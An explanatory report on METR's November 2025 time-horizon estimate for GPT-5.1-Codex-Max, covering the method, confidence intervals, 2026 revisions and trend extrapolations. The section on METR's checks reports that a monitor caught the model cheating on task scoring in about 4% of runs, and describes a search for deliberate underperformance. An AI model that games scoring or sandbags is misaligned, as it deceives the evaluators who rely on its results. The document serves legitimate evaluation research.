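# METR's November 2025 time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

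## What is a 50% time horizon, and how does METR measure it?

The 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI system can complete on its own, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced the measure in March 2025. On 19 November 2025, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR called this an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. It also concluded that six more months of development at the same pace carried low risk from the automation of AI research and from AI systems replicating on their own.

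METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and reading the results). It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. Donations fund most of its work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but several, including OpenAI, give it access to models and free tokens (the units of text used to measure a model's use).

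OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day METR published its estimate. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), the company trained the model on software engineering work such as writing and reviewing code changes, and recommends it only for coding. It was also the first model OpenAI trained in "compaction", a way to keep working beyond the context window, which is the limit on how much text a language model can take into account at once. When a session in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, nears that limit, the model cuts its history down to the most important parts and continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task requires.

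### The tasks and the human times

Most AI benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing nearly every task to passing nearly every task within a year or two, and the benchmark stops being informative. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the time horizon, says in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR wanted a single scale on which to plot many years of progress. METR chose the time humans take to complete tasks. This scale also reflected a weakness that exam-style tests missed, since models could solve olympiad mathematics and still fail at fairly simple errands with several steps.

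The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for a person who knows how, yet the equation is in some sense harder. Rein agreed and said METR wants to factor out expertise, so that what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires. He called this an open area.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks from three sets:

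- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks of one minute to 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.
- RE-Bench consists of seven research problems in machine learning, each with a length of eight hours. In one, the agent has to repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it.
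- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them to get a reading on early models like GPT-2, which can do almost nothing longer.

The paper counts 97 tasks from HCAST. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts 90, with the same total of 170.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked on the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks. In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable human time, they relied on researchers' estimates.

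The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean keeps a single slow worker from dominating the result, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts model performance better. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on them.

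Leaving out failed attempts is the most debatable of these choices. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed because they got bored or because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to guess early and move on, and that these reasons do not apply to a model. But counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the models' horizons come out too low. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. When the researchers applied their method to the humans, they got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with a model's.

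### The model's attempts

METR tests a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions, and has it attempt each task several times. METR used about eight runs per task in its March 2025 paper and now describes six as its standard. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per run, its highest limit up to then, although the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

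METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a model passes by cheating on the scoring, and count clear cases as failures. Counting these cases as failures changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about an hour.

### From passes and fails to a time horizon

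Models pass most short tasks and fail most long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to that decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the model's odds of success as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

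METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. The approach comes from item response theory, which is used to score standardized exams. An exam board estimates both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the answers, whereas METR takes difficulty from the human times and estimates only ability.

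METR reported a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These two figures are enough to recover the model's curve, because METR gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). The slope is therefore β = ln 4 / ln(162/30), or about 0.82. METR did not report this slope or the percentages below; they are calculated from its two rounded figures.

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success |
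|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 42% |
| 8 hours | 29% |

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon under three hours should still complete more than a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail almost a third of one-hour tasks.

Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. In a note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) pointed out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without requiring difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of time. A straight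 line fit fairly well over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. The 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is well outside this flat stretch, but its 80% horizon is on the edge of it, so the top rows of the table are less reliable than the others.

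Near its 50% time horizon, a model tends to pass some tasks consistently and fail others consistently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. A retry after a failure is therefore less likely to succeed than a 50% success rate suggests.

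METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to the resulting sample, records the horizon, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval runs from 75 to 350 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way. Much of that width reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. An easier selection would raise every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates.

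### What the figure does not mean

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can keep working. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in its internal tests. This is consistent with a horizon of under three hours, because OpenAI was reporting the model's own working time. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR would also treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

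The human in the comparison is skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes therefore doesn't mean that it can do work that would take that long for an employee who knows the code well.

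The horizon also does not measure how much of a job AI can take over. METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, with clear instructions and no need to work with other people. Kwa et al. found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. Horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR estimated that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even within software, a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean that every shorter task should be handed to AI. Some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's suite has far too few tasks to measure horizons at such levels.

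### The two trend lines

Kwa and colleagues compared leading models by plotting their horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes exponential growth. The points fell close to the line, even though release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Using 80% horizons instead gives 204 days.

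Recent models had been improving faster than that. The paper gives a doubling time of 143 days for the models of 2024, and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes this faster trend as a 4-month doubling. It is much less certain than the long-run trend because it is based on only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in it.

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with both trends. The model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the two trends' predictions and within the 95% confidence interval of each, so METR called the result on-trend.

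## How firm is the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes?

METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes is even less certain, with an interval of 9 to 80 minutes. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, both well inside the corresponding intervals for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

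METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 on the same tasks, so their errors are highly correlated and the data can help distinguish them despite this overlap. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its data, both models' horizons rose by about 28%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept its lead of 18%. The claim that it is slightly better than GPT-5 is therefore firmer than either model's figure. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with METR also pointed to a mild improvement.

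METR did the work in two weeks. It received an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one, and a day later that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected the published results after this notice, except where its report refers to the early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. That left at most a week for the final runs, and METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It did not say what the bug was or how much it had changed the results.

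### METR's own checks

METR wanted to know whether it was badly underestimating the model, since an overestimate would not weaken its conclusion that the risk was low. In most of its checks, it therefore looked for reasons the true horizon might be higher.

The largest adjustment concerns reward hacking. METR screened 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with a monitor based on GPT-5, which flagged 27. METR's reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of these, about 4% of all runs. The same monitor had caught 95% of a set of known cases from other models. METR scored the 14 runs as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the 50% horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes and the upper end of the interval from 6 hours to 10. The model might have solved some of these tasks without cheating, so a fair score could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

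METR also read through many failed runs by the early checkpoint to see whether the model or the task was at fault. Some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent did not have. Without the seven tasks METR judged faulty, the horizon is 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it examined only failures, so faulty tasks that a model passes too easily would stay in the data. If METR removed the seven tasks and counted the cheating runs as successes, the horizon would be about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

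These small changes to the data roughly double the estimate, although the result is still within the original interval.

A model's setup can also lower its score. METR set its 32-million-token limit partly because OpenAI's interface did not let the scaffold request several candidate outputs at once, so each action used more tokens. Performance improved little beyond 5 million tokens, so a higher limit was unlikely to help. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which gave an estimated horizon of under an hour, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which also seemed to do worse than METR's standard one. METR could not run these on exactly the same tasks. It suspects that Codex is designed for a different way of working, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold. The comparison gives no sign that METR's standard scaffold lowered the model's score, but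 a different scaffold might still do better.

The suite might also have had too few hard tasks left to measure a stronger model. To test this, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical "composite agent" that does as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. These figures are too high for any real agent because the composite includes every agent's lucky runs and possibly some cheating, but they show that the suite could measure a horizon well above that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

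METR also tested the model on two software projects, a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game built to a specification. It estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and it scored the results by hand. The model failed all ten attempts, as GPT-5 had, though one stargazing attempt got notably further than GPT-5's. The early checkpoint made six of the ten attempts. METR's 50% and 80% horizons imply about a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task, so failure on both projects was likely and does little to narrow the estimate.

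METR also looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, but called its evidence weak.

### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), to replace the original 170 tasks, now called TH1. METR's table of old TH1 results lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes instead of 162, with an interval of 81 to 411 minutes. METR did not explain the change, which is small compared with the interval.

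For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems and concluded that the move explained only a small part of the changes in its estimates. Most of the change came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

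METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the TH1.1 results on 3 February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 3 hours 57 minutes. This is almost 50% higher than the November estimate for the same model. GPT-5's estimate also rose. The last column of the table is calculated from METR's figures.

| Estimate | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5 | Lead over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, November 2025 | 162 min | 137 min | 18% |
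| TH1, January 2026 table | 173 min | 138 min | 25% |
| TH1.1, early 2026 | about 237 min | 214 min | 11% |

The lead is small in every version, as expected if the errors are shared. Comparisons between other models changed more. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.1 times that of GPT-5 on TH1 but 1.5 times on TH1.1. Shared tasks make comparisons more reliable, but some models gain more than others from a particular set of new tasks.

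On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. Instead of maximizing only the probability of the observed results, its code maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term, a form of regularization, penalizes steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR fixed the problem by raising C to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible and lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 20% cut would lower the February estimate from 3 hours 57 minutes to about 3 hours 10 minutes, so the corrected value should lie between the two. The original 2 hours 42 minutes came from the same faulty fitting method and was probably slightly too high for the tasks METR used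 at the time.

### Too few tasks of the right length

In December 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Passing one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure, passed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours. But it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and its horizon was 59 minutes.

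METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, many of which involve cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by training on similar problems. It could do so unintentionally, because AI companies want to improve these skills anyway. The time horizon would then overstate the model's ability at other work.

METR later tested a narrower version of this concern by leaving out the TH1.1 tasks that have public instructions and solutions, about 15% of the total. This changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done so well on RE-Bench's five public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have on the estimate.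 The test can't detect training on problems that resemble the private tasks.

METR agrees that the selection of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and its published intervals already allow for it.

METR's estimates became less reliable as models improved. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is far below that limit, so it is more reliable than the estimates for its strongest successors.

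### Uncertain human times

METR calculates its intervals as if the length of each task were known exactly, but according to Nguyen and Fithian, the lengths of 29% of the TH1.1 tasks are expert estimates because METR had no usable human times. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only 5 of 31.

In March 2026, METR estimated the size of the errors in its task lengths. It compared different people's times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. This makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

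METR estimated how much noise in the task lengths affects the horizons by adding artificial noise, measuring how the horizons changed as it increased, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 36%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It raised the 80% horizons of all models, so the 30-minute estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon may be too low.

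METR's decision to leave out failed human attempts lowers the 50% horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

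### The choice of curve

METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. The fitting method heavily penalizes failures to which the curve assigns a very low probability, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

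METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite. Most of the alternative estimates fell within the published intervals. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate each model's slope separately.

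In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. In their fuller model, based on item response theory, each task also has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on which AI systems pass it. Two tasks of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty.

The reanalysis fitted both models to four-fifths of the task families and tested their predictions on the rest. Both did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures, and that curve had done better than METR's original method on 11. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the relation between human time and difficulty is nearly flat. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the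 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Their model also gives each AI system an ability score that need not be expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's figures are thus a good measure of the systems' relative capability, even where the conversion into human time is doubtful.

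METR acknowledged in January 2026 that a spline would be better. It had kept the simpler curve partly to keep its method easy to understand, and partly because the 80% horizon began as little more than a robustness check.

### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend might be a product of the logistic curve. With only a model's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope, it was possible to reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks the model had passed. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments under shash42's post that other curves also produce exponential growth, and showed one example. On this account, the trend comes from the data. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of length, models find the longer ones harder, and their raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

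In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor too, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down without changing slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check with the public data.

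Forecasts for future models can differ even when the doubling time for past models is reliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar results for past models, but their forecasts differed widely.

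## What did the result imply for the trend, and did the extrapolation hold?

METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was consistent with time horizons doubling every 7 months and with doubling every 4 months, so it could not show which trend was right. From the same starting point, the faster trend gives horizons 2.4 times as long as the slower one after one year, and 6 times as long after two years.

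### The step from GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 104 days after GPT-5, and the measured horizon rose from 137 to 162 minutes. Taken alone, this step gives a doubling time of

104 × ln 2 / ln(162/137) ≈ 430 days

The increase from GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes implies a doubling time of about 14 months, twice that of the slower trend. Starting from GPT-5, a 7-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about 192 minutes by November, and a 4-month doubling time about 247 minutes. METR could still place the new model between the two trends because neither trend line passes through GPT-5. If the 7-month line was below 162 minutes in November, it was below 116 minutes in August, so GPT-5 was already well above it.

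A doubling time calculated from one model to the next is unreliable because small errors in either estimate change it greatly. METR's January 2026 table for the original tasks lists the same two models at 138 and 173 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 10 months, while the TH1.1 estimates of 214 and 237 minutes give 23 months. Doubling times calculated over longer periods are steadier. In the January table, OpenAI's horizon rises from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a doubling time of about 8 months.

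Comparing models from different companies can instead make progress look too fast. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* compared GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 56 days later and had an estimate of 870 minutes. The difference implies a doubling time of 49 days. The newsletter also calculated that the Opus estimate was at the high end of the normal scatter around an exponential trend. Both time-horizon estimates predate METR's March 2026 correction.

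### From hours to a month of work

Extrapolations often use a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, as a milestone. That is 62 times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or just under six doublings. The table shows when a model would reach that milestone, counting from 19 November 2025, for METR's central estimate and for both ends of its confidence interval.

| Horizon in November 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
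|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | End of 2029 | March 2028 |
| 162 minutes | May 2029 | November 2027 |
| 350 minutes | September 2028 | Mid-2027 |

The top of the confidence interval is 4.7 times the bottom, a difference of 2.2 doublings. That range moves the date by almost 16 months on the slower trend and 9 months on the faster one. Choosing one trend over the other moves it by 18 months. All of these dates assume that the trend continues well beyond the tasks METR had used to measure it, the longest of which took people about 30 hours.

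### How forecasters read the trend

Many forecasters had already revised their views in August 2025, after METR measured GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought an 8-hour horizon was plausible by then because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Progress had sped up, but without a very large jump. The post estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

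Others compared the results with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In the discussion under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the commenter β-redex pointed out that the scenario's 80% horizon reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and β-redex did not expect any model to reach 4 hours within the year. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, were also lower than in the scenario, at 75% instead of 85%.

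GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon of about 30 minutes was still an eighth of what the scenario's curve required, with six weeks of the year left. Even the upper end of its interval, 80 minutes, was a third of the required length. This was good evidence against that curve, but it did not rule out faster growth from a lower starting point.

By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the best model to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12 in early March. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative.

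### METR's six-month upper bound

METR's risk assessment depended on how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months if the trend held. METR calculated an upper bound in three steps:

1. It resampled its data with the same hierarchical bootstrap it uses for confidence intervals. Each sample gave one estimate of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years, and one of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
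2. Within each sample, it projected that horizon forward at that growth rate, starting 60 days before the model's release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

Starting the projection 60 days earlier allows for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. This raises the projection by about 22% if horizons double every seven months, and by 41% if they double every four.

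The bound was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. OpenAI's horizon would have had to double about every three months to reach it from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, but only every six months from the upper end of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of the bound's height came from uncertainty about the starting point, so it did not depend on extremely fast growth.

METR acknowledged that there were many ways to do the calculation but judged that most would give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as a conservative limit. It chose the 60-day offset before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. METR said that confidential information it received later, which outsiders cannot check, supported the 20-hour limit.

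The calculation accounts for uncertainty in the measurements and the past growth rate, but it assumes no break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR also noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

### Did the bound hold?

The bound applied to OpenAI's models, and the evidence suggests that it held for those METR measured. GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes, less than half the bound, even before the March 2026 correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added in February, did not match Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AGI Progress Journal*. METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April. A month later, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned for the first time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that GPT-5.4 was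 below 16 hours and therefore within the 20-hour limit.

The test is incomplete because METR meant the bound to cover models OpenAI was using internally as well as released ones. GPT-5.5 was public by May 2026, but METR listed it among the recent models it had no time horizon for. If OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 or a similar model in April, METR's published results do not show whether that model was within the bound.

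Anthropic's models improved faster. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, but the March correction lowered it to about 12 hours. METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, which is above the bound but below 20 hours. That estimate is higher than the level at which METR considers its measurements reliable. These results do not contradict METR's projection, which was for OpenAI, but 13 hours 25 minutes would have been wrong as a limit for the whole industry within six months.

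A direct comparison with these later models is somewhat unfair to the projection, because METR calculated it on the old tasks. On TH1.1, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself rose from 162 to about 237 minutes. Scaling the bound by the same factor gives

13 hours 25 minutes × 237/162 ≈ 19.6 hours

The 237-minute figure predates the March correction. Reducing it by 20%, the largest cut METR reported, would lower the scaled bound to 15.7 hours. Mythos Preview falls between this bound and the uncorrected one, so it is unclear whether it exceeded the bound once both are on the same scale. The 20-hour limit, scaled the same way, becomes 23 to 29 hours. These conversions keep the old growth rate. A bound calculated entirely from TH1.1 would probably be higher, because horizons grow faster on the new tasks.

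The central trends predicted less accurately than the upper bound. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in November 2025, a 7-month doubling time predicts a best horizon of about 8 hours in April 2026, and a 4-month doubling time predicts about 11. Mythos Preview's 17 hours exceeded both predictions, though this is again a single step between two uncertain estimates.

### The revised doubling times

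When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it also recalculated its trends. The growth factors in the table follow from its doubling times.

| Models included | TH1 doubling time | Growth per year | TH1.1 doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

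The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of testing them again. The trend since 2023 is a better comparison. Its doubling time is about a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1, though the 95% intervals overlap (107 to 161 days on TH1.1 and 129 to 211 on TH1).

The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The set of models also changed, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. The doubling time is therefore more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to the treatment of human times, which made little difference in ErnestScribbler's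 reanalysis.

Nguyen and Fithian found that models need little improvement in ability to go from a 2-minute to a 30-minute time horizon, which may also explain some of the speed-up since 2023. GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes on TH1.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60, so the trend since 2023 includes most of that range. The growth from GPT-5 onward does not, because those models started well above 30 minutes.

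METR's next update came on 20 November 2026, a year and a day after its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added TH2, a set of much longer tasks. Across TH1.1 and TH2, the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

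A work week is roughly 40 hours. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives about 9 hours for November 2026 on the 7-month trend and 22 hours on the 4-month trend. Even starting from the higher TH1.1 estimate of 237 minutes gives only 13 and 32 hours. The 4-month trend was much closer, but still too slow. If 40 hours is right and the horizon continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month around the middle of 2027. That is several months before the earlier of the two central dates calculated from the 2025 result.

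However, the new measurements rely on weaker data about how long tasks take people. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR overestimated the times for the longest tasks by more than those for shorter ones, the trend would look steeper than it is.

### Will the growth continue?

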